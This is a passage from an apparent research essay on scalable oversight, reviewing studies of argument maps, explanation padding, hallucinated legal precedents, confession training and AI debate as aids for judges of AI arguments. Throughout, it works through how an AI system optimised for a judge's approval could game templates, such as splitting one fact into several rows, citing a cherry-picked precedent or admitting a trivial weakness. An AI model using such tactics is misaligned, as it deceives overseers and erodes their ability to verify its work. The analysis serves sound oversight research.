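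Even a clear benefit in such a test would not address the main difficulty with AI arguments, which is that a model trained for a judge's approval is rewarded for winning. The analysts in these experiments were trying to be right and had no reason to prefer one tribe or one cause of an explosion over another, and the procedure still didn't make them measurably more accurate. A model rewarded for winning may also exploit a procedure's loose definitions. Greater ability may not prevent this. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models and found that those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change them under pressure towards a particular answer.

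In the payments example, the AI system needs to convince the judge that collisions cause the crashes, because its patch only prevents collisions. With the log evidence in one row, the matrix gives collisions −2 and faulty memory −1, so the patch looks like the wrong repair. But the system can split that evidence into three rows: the requests overlapped, they wrote to the same record, and the second began before the first had finished. Each row is true and counts against faulty memory, whose total is now −3. Collisions now rank first without any new evidence, and the same trick would work if the memory really were faulty.

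In debate, an opponent could point out that the three rows describe one fact, but in consultancy the judge would have to notice this without help. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found in a 2020 experiment that people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see.

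## Whether readers judge better when an argument is laid out in parts

The experiments on intelligence techniques mostly tested the people who followed the procedure, whereas a judge of AI arguments reads what another party has laid out. Research on argument maps is closer to the judge's situation. An argument map is a diagram of a claim, the reasons for it, the objections and how they connect. Teachers use maps mainly to train students, but a few recent experiments have used them to present an AI system's reasoning.

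### What a map brings out

This argument is adapted from an example in Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*: Australia should set up safe injecting rooms for heroin addicts. Such rooms have reduced deaths among addicts in other countries, so they would do the same in Australia.

Written out in words, with unstated premises in brackets, the map looks like this:

- Australia should set up safe injecting rooms, because
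  - the rooms would reduce deaths among addicts in Australia, because
    - they have done so in other countries, and
    - [Australia is like those countries in the ways that matter]; and
  - [the rooms would not have other serious costs to society]; and
  - [Australia should reduce these deaths if it can do so without such costs].

Three of the premises at the bottom of the map never appear in the paragraph. The one about other countries is an obvious place to attack the argument, and someone reading only the paragraph could easily miss it.

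Twardy's students looked for missing premises with the Rabbit Rule, which requires every important term in a conclusion to appear in each reason for it. The conclusion about injecting rooms contains the word "should", but the stated reasons only describe what the rooms do, so a premise is missing. Twardy found that bright students kept breaking this simple rule for half the semester, probably because they filled in the gaps in their heads. Nonsense can also easily satisfy the rule. For example, "Socrates is a man" and "all elephants are mortal" together contain both terms of "Socrates is mortal".

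A map also separates premises that need each other from reasons that stand alone. Confusing the two was the most common mistake Twardy saw, and it can matter a great deal. Suppose two premises are independent and each is 80% likely to be true. If the conclusion needs both, the probability that it has the support it needs is only 0.64. If either is enough, the probability is

1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96

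An AI system could make a weak case look nearly certain by diagramming two linked premises as separate reasons, but the judge would at least be able to see from the diagram which connection to question.

People who say that argument maps work can mean three things. Making maps might teach people to reason better. Reading a map might help people understand and remember an argument. Or a map might help readers reject a false conclusion that the arguer wants them to accept. Only this last effect bears directly on gaming, and researchers have studied it least.

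### Training people by having them make maps

Twardy, who was at Monash University, was sceptical at first. Students on a mapping course at the nearby University of Melbourne had improved much more on a critical thinking test than Monash students had. Twardy took over teaching the course to find out whether the gains depended on its founder's enthusiasm. His class of about 135 students gained 0.72 standard deviations, compared with about 0.8 under the founder and about 0.3 on typical courses elsewhere.

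These figures are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.72 raises the average student to a score higher than about 76% of the class had at the start.

The course's founder, Van Gelder, later pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a semester of mapping. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (Van Gelder, 2015) put the average gain at about 0.7, and at 0.85 for the 15 most intensive courses. Other researchers' estimates were 0.11 for a semester at university and 0.34 for critical thinking courses in general. These comparisons are loose because the students, teachers and tests differed. Van Gelder acknowledged that nobody had run a large randomised trial.

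*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) added a control group and a better test. Over several years, 105 Princeton students took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. They got 2.6 more logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test right at the end than at the start, while 56 control students got 0.5 more right. Dividing the difference by the variation in students' gains gives a d of 0.71. Dividing it by the variation in their starting scores would give about 0.5, so the result isn't quite as close to van Gelder's as it looks.

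Cullen and colleagues also compared 15 essays from the seminar with 44 from a lecture course, using a grader who didn't know who had written them. The seminar essays scored higher (d = 0.87), but with so few essays the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48.

Princeton's enrolment rules ruled out random assignment, so the researchers mainly recruited controls who had wanted a place in the seminar. A bigger problem is that the seminar students practised for at least ten hours a week, with coaching in class and detailed written feedback, while the controls had no training in argument analysis. An equally demanding course using only prose might have worked as well. Cullen and colleagues say that their design can't separate the effect of the maps from the rest of the teaching.

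*A critical review of argument visualization tools* (van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues) describes an earlier experiment that randomly assigned 60 students, working in pairs, to organise evidence about a scientific problem as a graph, a matrix or text. Their later tests and essays showed no significant difference between the formats, though the students had used the software only briefly.

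The wider literature has similar weaknesses. *Charting the field* (Chang, Lin and Hwang, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of mapping in higher education, of which 34 compared groups without properly random assignment and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The studies mostly measured test scores, the quality of students' maps, and essays. The review calls for large randomised trials. A newer meta-analysis of 14 studies, announced by Fairleigh Dickinson University (2026), found gains in critical thinking and writing, but those outcomes also measure what students learned.

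Even if all these gains are real, they were made by students who spent months mapping other people's arguments. Those students had to find the hidden premises themselves, whereas a template leaves that work to the arguer, who may prefer to keep them hidden. A developer could follow the courses more closely by having the judge or a separate model map the argument from the arguer's prose.

### Remembering and understanding a mapped argument

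Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, tested people who read maps made by someone else. In their first experiment, 131 students had ten minutes to study 30 statements for and against the claim that computers can think, either as text or as a map. In a lecture hall, map readers recalled more than text readers, averaging 8.0 out of 28 compared with 5.8. In separate booths, the averages were 6.2 and 4.3.

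Map readers didn't understand the argument any better. The comprehension test listed 12 of the statements and asked whether each one supported or opposed the main claim, so guessing would give a score of about 6. Text readers averaged 7.1 in the hall and 7.4 in the booths, while map readers averaged 6.6 and 6.5, but the difference between formats was not significant. This is disappointing for maps, since their main purpose is to show which statements are reasons and which are objections. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that students who expected a test may have memorised the statements without thinking much about them, and that they may have needed more training with maps.

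The second experiment used a different topic and 286 students. Immediately afterwards, map readers again recalled more, by 10.8 to 7.8 out of 24 when the argument had 30 statements and by 6.5 to 5.3 when it had 50. Among the 199 students who came back a week later, the advantage was no longer significant.

A third experiment had students reorganise a text themselves. According to the summary in *Charting the field*, those who made maps or indented outlines recalled more than those who wrote summaries. The result for outlines gives some support to ordering an argument's parts without drawing a diagram. But a judge can usually reread an argument, so recall matters less than comprehension, and remembering a false argument well doesn't protect a judge from believing it.

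### Rejecting a false conclusion

Few experiments have asked people to judge both sound and unsound arguments in different formats. The closest is *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which 204 people each answered 15 puzzles, read an AI-written argument for one answer to each, and then answered again. In five of the 15, the argument defended a wrong answer. Some participants had verbal puzzles, such as ordering seven objects from clues, and others completed visual patterns. Within each group, some read the arguments as interactive maps and others as text with the same content.

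The effect of the map depended on the type of puzzle. The table gives the change, in percentage points, when people read a map instead of text:

| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | −14.4 | +11.2 |
| Right answers accepted | −2.6 | −18.6 |
| Discrimination | +11.8 | −29.8 |

Wang and colleagues report the 14.4-point and 18.6-point changes directly, and both are statistically significant. The other two changes in acceptance follow from the coefficients of their statistical model and could be due to chance, so the discrimination figures are rough.

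With verbal puzzles, the map helped only on the hard ones, where it cut acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points. Many of the bad arguments for those puzzles drew a false conclusion from true facts, and a map shows each of those steps separately. With visual puzzles, the map turned shapes into statements, which readers then had to compare with the picture. They spent 28 seconds on each puzzle with the map, compared with 37 with the text, and seem to have assumed that a tidy explanation was correct.

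People preferred the less effective format for both kinds of puzzle, so a developer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the wrong one each time. They found the map less satisfying and harder to use than text on verbal puzzles, but more satisfying and more helpful on visual puzzles.

The text version already had headings and bullet points, so it was closer to a template with labelled entries than to free prose. The gain on verbal puzzles therefore came from drawing the connections between the parts, and we can't learn from this experiment whether a template that requires those parts would help.

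The arguer was also fairly easy to beat. GPT-5.4 wrote the bad arguments for wrong answers chosen at random, and nobody had trained it to win. A system under optimisation pressure could learn to defend the most believable wrong answer and to put its false step where readers seldom look. Each puzzle also contained all the information needed to solve it, so a patient reader could check everything, which a weak judge of a software patch or a medical claim often can't do.

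In another experiment, reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check flawed solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. Error detection was 73.5% with ordinary text and 85.6% with an interactive graph. It was 80.6% with text that people could step through, with key numbers highlighted and a summary of the problem alongside, so more than half of the improvement didn't require a graph.

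Those figures are weak evidence of how well people can tell sound solutions from flawed ones, because the pool contained 450 flawed solutions and only 50 sound ones. A format that only made people more suspicious could score very well on this test while also leading them to reject true claims.

Structure may also make readers more trusting. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes software for checking AI answers against research papers, cites earlier work in which laying out advice in Toulmin's parts strengthened some of the trusting beliefs people held. *PaperTrail* takes this as a sign that the parts can help people trust advice as much as it deserves, but that would follow only if trust rose more for good advice than for bad.

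Explanations simpler than a map may provide some protection. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and related it to the AI's verdict didn't increase people's reliance on wrong advice compared with no explanation. This is probably because readers could compare the explanation with the evidence, although the paper warns that cherry-picked quotations could still be very persuasive.

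Software that maps AI answers is arriving before anyone has established whether it helps people catch errors. In *Glassbox*, Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026) describe a chat system that attaches a map to each answer. They found that making two models reason in Toulmin's parts changed the models' own accuracy by less than one point in five of six comparisons and lowered it by 4.7 points in the sixth. The models therefore seem to lose few correct answers by using this form. They leave testing whether the maps help people notice planted errors to future work.

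*Glassbox* also lets the reader change a map. In one demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept another request to review a paper, and the system rates the case for accepting at 40%. The researcher raises the confidence in a premise about having enough time from 60% to 90%, and the rating goes up to 52%. After the researcher submits the change with a note, the model also drops an objection that the note answers, and the rating reaches 63%. A judge could use this feature to find out which premise a conclusion depends on most, but a judge who already wanted to say yes could also use it to raise the rating until it supported that answer.

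## Whether stated mechanisms, precedents and weaknesses inform or only persuade

A clear layout helps a judge only if the entries contain something worth knowing. Take the payments patch again, but suppose that it doesn't work. One server has a faulty memory chip that makes the program stall and then crash. While the program stalls, requests pile up and overlap, so the collisions in the logs are a symptom, and preventing them won't stop the crashes. An AI system that claims the patch will work could fill in the template in either of these ways:

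| Part | Honest entry | Gamed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Two requests write to the same record just before each crash. This probably causes the crash, and the patch makes the second request wait. Nobody has reproduced the crash. | The patch adds a lock, which lets only one request at a time change a record. Overlapping writes are a well-known cause of crashes. |
| Precedent | Engineers have made the same change in ten programs. It ended the crashes in two of them, including the refunds program. | The same change ended the crashes in the refunds program. |
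| Weakest link | Most of the crashes happen on one server, which collisions don't explain. | Each request will take about two milliseconds longer. |

The honest entries come from a system that has misdiagnosed the crash but reports the information it has. An engineer who read them would probably look at that server first. The sentences in the gamed column could also all be true, but the engineer would learn almost nothing from them about whether the patch works.

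### Mechanisms that only sound like explanations

A judge can use a good mechanism to predict what else should be true. For example, if overlapping writes crash the program, two simultaneous requests should crash a healthy test machine. The gamed entry describes how locks work and what causes crashes in general, so the judge can't use it to predict anything about this program. Psychologists have tested whether readers notice when an explanation is empty.

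In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues had people rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these findings, that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions also attributed the effect to brain circuitry in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

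In the original study, the 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated bad explanations higher when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when those included it.

Väth and colleagues then had 430 people rate up to four explanations each, on a scale from −3 to 3. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised the ratings of people with little expertise, and the effect faded as expertise increased. This time, though, it did not clearly help bad explanations more than good ones. That would be less harmful, because a judge choosing between two padded explanations would still tend to pick the better one. People's weak preference for good explanations is more worrying. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones explained nothing.

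Väth and colleagues also report a classroom version, in which 887 biology and biochemistry students rated the explanations of the finding about knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.87 points higher than the bad one without neuroscience but only 0.21 points higher with it, mainly because the good explanation became less satisfying. The test used a single item and the results varied a lot from year to year, but they suggest that padding can obscure a sound mechanism as well as make an empty one look better.

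A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, cited by Väth and colleagues, found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect. It influenced how satisfied people felt more than mock jurors' verdicts, which is somewhat reassuring because a judge of AI arguments has to give a verdict.

Padding other than neuroscience can also make explanations more appealing. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that longer explanations were more satisfying, and that length and neuroscience each contributed separately. When people compared a good explanation with a bad one directly, they usually chose the good one, except, according to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, when only the bad one contained neuroscience. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people also prefer explanations that give more causes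 or attach an empty label to the phenomenon.

Pictures seem to matter much less. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on an earlier finding that brain images make text more credible. When that failed, they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect. The danger probably lies in wording that sounds like a causal explanation, and a template that requires a mechanism encourages such wording.

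Requiring a mechanism might still help at an earlier stage, by making the arguer notice that it doesn't have one. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) had 198 Americans rate how well they understood six policies, such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then explain how two of them worked. Afterwards, their average rating of their understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among those who gave their opinions both before and after, the average distance from neutral also fell, from 1.41 points to 1.28. In a second experiment, listing reasons for a position lowered people's ratings of their understanding less than explaining the policy did, and didn't moderate their positions.

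The effect on opinions hasn't replicated. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records two later attempts that failed. In the first, from 2021, people again reported understanding the policies less after trying to explain them, but their positions didn't become more moderate. In the second, from 2023, positions were more extreme when people set out their understanding. So having to explain a mechanism seems to expose ignorance without changing the conclusion. An AI system that found a gap in its account of the crash might likewise keep its conclusion and avoid mentioning the gap.

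AI judges also respond to explanations, and their mistakes are easier to measure because researchers can give them questions with known answers. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight language models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each model with a different answer that another model had reached. The challenges were right about half of the time. Some contained only the answer, and others included half or all of the other model's reasoning. Kim and Khashabi also tried a blunt assertion of the answer, and a comparison in which the model saw its own argument and the rival one side by side. On average, the models switched to the rival answer this often:

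| What the model received | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, for assessment | 16% | 32% | 15 points |
| Answer with half of the reasoning | 34% | 52% | 18 points |
| Answer with all of the reasoning | 45% | 66% | 21 points |
| "The answer should be…" | 76% | 93% | 17 points |
| Both arguments side by side | 31% | 56% | 25 points |

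Compared with the answer alone, full reasoning increased judges' acceptance of right answers by 35 points and of wrong ones by 29. It helped them a little in telling right answers from wrong ones, but mostly made them more likely to accept either. The blunt assertion, which had no reasoning, persuaded them even more.

Fuller reasoning improved discrimination, but it could still make a judge less accurate, because a judge that is usually right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Suppose a judge starts with right answers to 80 questions out of 100 and is then challenged on every one. At the rates in the table, challenges with full reasoning would lead the judge to abandon 36 right answers and correct 13 wrong ones, leaving it with 57 right. Challenges without reasoning would lead it to abandon 13 and correct 6, leaving it with 73.

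These were models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, and newer ones may be harder to persuade. On the other hand, the wrong arguments were unintentional mistakes by other models that nobody had trained to persuade.

The best way to check a mechanism is to have the arguer derive a prediction from it that wouldn't follow from a rival explanation, before anyone runs the test. For the payments program, the judge could have someone remove the patch and send two requests at once to a healthy machine. The program should crash if collisions are the cause and keep running if a memory chip is. In the honest entry, the arguer almost suggests this test by admitting that nobody has reproduced the crash. The gamed entry would fail if the judge asked for such a test.

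### Precedents that exist but don't fit

An AI system can also invent a precedent. In 2023, two New York lawyers representing a client in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a document that cited at least six court decisions made up by ChatGPT. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents, the lawyers at first stood by the decisions when the court and their opponents questioned them. They submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Because an AI system can invent both a precedent and the evidence for it, whoever judges an AI-generated argument has to look for its precedents in an independent record.

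Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). His database mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so it misses fakes that nobody noticed. The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are very many cases, all things considered.

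Some penalties are now much larger than the one in the Avianca case. In December 2025, a federal judge in Oregon imposed $110,000 in fines and legal fees on two lawyers for what he called "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to the ABA Journal. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the court also struck out the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. In August 2026, a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

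Courts can also reward the people who do the checking. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

Fabricated references get through when nobody has much reason to check them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 were hallucinated. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Checking whether a reference exists is easy to automate. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million known ones and flags any it can't find. A company could similarly check arguments against its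 maintenance records and reject any that cite a repair not recorded there.

It is harder to check what a precedent shows than whether it exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new court rule requiring filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A database search can show whether an authority exists, but according to Hicks, only a careful reading will reveal that a real case doesn't support the point it's cited for. Lawyers also use a service called a citator to check whether a later court has overturned the decision.

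*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a recent Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the difference mattered. The defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and false statements of the law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without checking the citations and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

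A precedent can pass all these checks and still mislead. The refunds program did crash, engineers did make the same change, and the crashes stopped, but the gamed entry leaves out the eight programs in which the change failed.

A little probability shows how much this matters. Suppose that the change either usually works, ending 80% of such crashes, or rarely works, ending 20%, and the judge considers these equally likely. If someone picks one past attempt at random and it turns out to be a success, the probability that the change usually works rises from 50% to 80%. But if an AI system can search ten past attempts for a success, it will almost certainly find one if the change usually works. If the change rarely works, and the attempts are independent, the probability of finding at least one is still

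1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

The success the system cites should therefore raise the judge's confidence only from 50% to 53%. A judge who assumes the example was chosen at random will be far too confident. The full record of two successes in ten attempts would be evidence against the change, because that result is 4,096 times as likely if the change rarely works.

A template modelled on the lawyer's duty to disclose adverse authority would require the failures to be disclosed, but somebody would still have to decide which cases belong in the record. The refunds crashes might have occurred on every server, while the payments crashes mostly occur on one. A record limited to crashes that kept happening on a single server might contain three cases, none of which a software change had solved. Leaving out some of the eight failures might also be honest, if those crashes plainly had other causes.

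You can't look up in a database which cases are similar enough to count, and a weak judge may not know enough about crashes to decide. It would help if someone other than the arguer defined the group of similar cases before anyone looked up their outcomes. In debate, the critic could also propose a different group and explain why it fits better.

### Weaknesses that cost nothing to admit

The weakest link, stated honestly, would lead an engineer to the faulty server. The one chosen to game the template, a delay of two milliseconds, is irrelevant to whether the crashes will stop, but it might still make the argument more believable. People who are trying to deceive usually hide faults, so readers tend to take an admission as a sign of honesty.

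When a damaging fact about a client is going to come out anyway, trial lawyers mention it first, a tactic psychologists call stealing thunder. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) gave mock jurors three versions of the same trial, in which the damaging fact never came up, the opposing side revealed it, or the side it hurt revealed it first. The fact did less damage when the side it hurt revealed it than when the opposing side did, apparently because the disclosure made the lawyer more credible. Jurors heard the same fact in both cases, so their different reactions came from who revealed it.

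Opponents can undo the effect. Dolnik, Case and Williams found in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003) that the effect disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used the tactic on them. A critic in a debate about the patch could similarly point out that two milliseconds is a convenient weakness to admit, then mention the server.

How persuasive it is to raise a problem also depends on whether the arguer then refutes it. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999) combined many experiments that compared one-sided messages with messages that also mentioned the other side. Messages that raised objections and refuted them were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that only mentioned objections were slightly less persuasive. In advertising, however, mentioning a drawback without refuting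 it made the message more credible and no less persuasive, perhaps because people expect advertisers to hide faults.

Outside advertising, admitting a weakness without rebutting it tends to make an argument a little less persuasive, while admitting and rebutting it tends to make the argument more persuasive. An AI system rewarded when its arguments are accepted would therefore have a reason to add a rebuttal, such as "Most of the crashes happen on one server, but that server handles the most requests, so it has the most collisions." This looks like a serious answer, but it is false if the servers share the traffic equally. The judge should check the traffic figures before giving the system credit for candour.

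These experiments measured persuasion, and they didn't test whether admissions helped people tell true claims from false ones. There is a further reason to doubt that a compulsory admission would. Suppose half of all arguments come from honest systems, which always admit a weakness, and half come from systems that game the template. If only one in five of the gaming systems would volunteer a weakness, the probability that a system that does so is honest is

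0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83

or 83%. Once a template requires every system to admit something, the admission by itself leaves that probability at 50%. A judge who keeps reacting as if admissions were voluntary will trust the gaming systems too much. Only the content of an admission can tell the judge anything.

Requiring the weakness to be a way the claim itself could be false would exclude the most trivial entries. Two milliseconds of delay would not qualify, because the patch could slow every request and still stop the crashes. An entry that would qualify is "The diagnosis may be wrong because most of the crashes happen on one server." A system could still choose a mild doubt over a serious one, and with an obfuscated argument even an honest system may not know where the flaw is. The judge could therefore ask a second model to list possible weaknesses without seeing the arguer's choice, and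 then ask the arguer about any that look more serious.

### Rewarding the admission separately

An arguer that must name the weakest link in its argument has an incentive to answer poorly, because a good answer makes the judge more likely to reject the claim. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write a confession after its answer, and they rewarded the two separately.

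1. The model answers, and the answer earns its usual reward.
2. The model then has to report whether it complied with its instructions, including their spirit, and where it fell short.
3. A separate grader rewards the report only for honesty, and this grade has no effect on the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated in its answer can therefore keep the reward for that answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated. In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so if it had misbehaved in 20% of them, for example, it would have concealed 22% of its misbehaviour. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest.

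The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the second reward. That seems reasonable for a flagrant breach, since a false confession has to fit the answer and the grader can often compare the two. It is less obvious for an argument's weakest link. A confession covers whether the model followed its instructions, and a system can follow all of them and still be wrong. It also can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. The system in the patch example has no information about the memory chip, so the most it can report is that its argument left out the server and the eight failed repairs, which would be enough for an engineer to find the fault.

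To use this method, a developer would move the weakest link out of the argument and into a separate report. The judge would have to rule on the patch without reading that report, because otherwise the system would lose its reward for acceptance if it was honest about the server. The engineers deciding whether to install the patch could read both the argument and the report. But training would still reward the system for a misleading argument, as long as it admitted afterwards that the argument was misleading.

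## Which rules of debate help a judge find the truth

An engineer who reads only the gamed entries for the payments patch has no reason to ask about the faulty server, but an opponent who knew of it would bring it up. Debate experiments include such an opponent and impose rules that resemble an argument template, such as word limits, software checks of quotations against a source, and separate stages for accusation and rebuttal. In most of these experiments, researchers told the debaters what to argue, and in a few they selected the most persuasive of several drafts, but none of the debaters had trained against the judge.

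### What an opponent adds

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and to pick up to three short passages as evidence. Online workers, who could consult the whole story, then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They did best with the story and the chosen passages but no arguments, though adding the arguments had no clear effect.

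Each writer had worked alone, so neither argument answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They gave 16 carefully chosen judges up to five minutes for each decision. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading the arguments and counterarguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

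These judges could consult the story themselves, but only briefly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only the arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy partway through the study. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate was no better than consultancy, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at deceiving or rebutting.

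Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear advantage with AI debaters. They also hid the story, and at each turn a second model picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts. The judges' accuracy was as follows:

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

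Replacing the consultant with two debaters raised accuracy from 78% to 88% for human judges and from 54% to 76% for AI judges.

Khan and colleagues also varied how hard they selected for persuasiveness. As consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. In debate, more persuasive models had a larger advantage when defending the right answer, and judges became more accurate. This is the best evidence that mild optimisation for persuasiveness can help the judge when there is an opponent, but it comes from questions about short stories, where a few lines of text can often expose a false answer.

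### Quotations checked against the source

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, when a debater marks words as a quotation, software labels them verified if they exactly match text in the story and unverified otherwise. Judges are told to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues highlighted genuine quotations in yellow and limited them to 250 characters per turn, so the two debaters together could reveal up to about 1.8% of an average story in each round.

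The best sign that quotations help by themselves comes from the early null results. In the 90-second experiment, people were more accurate with the story and the chosen passages than with the story alone, even though half the passages came from writers defending a wrong answer.

But consultants could use verified quotations too, and AI judges still scored only 54% with those consultants. A genuine quotation can still mislead. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in their human consultancies to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. For the payments patch, software could confirm that a quoted log entry exists and shows two overlapping requests, and the judge would still believe the wrong diagnosis. An opponent could quote the entries showing that most of the crashes happened on one server. Like checking citations, checking quotations therefore seems to remove invented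 evidence but not selective evidence.

The opponent can also fail at this. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the debater arguing for the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

Quotations also help most when the judge lacks a text that settles the question. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in which the AI judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. But debate reliably improved on the judge answering alone only when the judge couldn't see the source text. Results on the other tasks were mixed. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from giving the judge facts rather than from helping the judge weigh an argument.

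Consultancy may also look worse than it should when researchers force the consultant to defend an answer it would never have given. When Kenton and colleagues let the AI choose its own side, judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

### A critic the judge can use

If the judge can already see the whole problem, a critic can help only by contributing something other than hidden facts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps in this situation. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that solved the problem.

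They scored the judges with macro-F1, which penalises a judge who approves everything. For wrong solutions, the score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were deserved, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. The same calculation for correct solutions gives a second score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

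The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models:

| Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the solution, no critic | Judge checked the solution, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
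| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what it had heard, based on a review of transcripts in which it had reached the right verdict. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judge checked less when a critic was present and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

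Those two critics were also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, whereas the successful critics were clearly better. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does and the judge verifies what the critic says. The experiment can't establish whether one condition alone would be enough, because it tested only five pairs and the same two failed both conditions.

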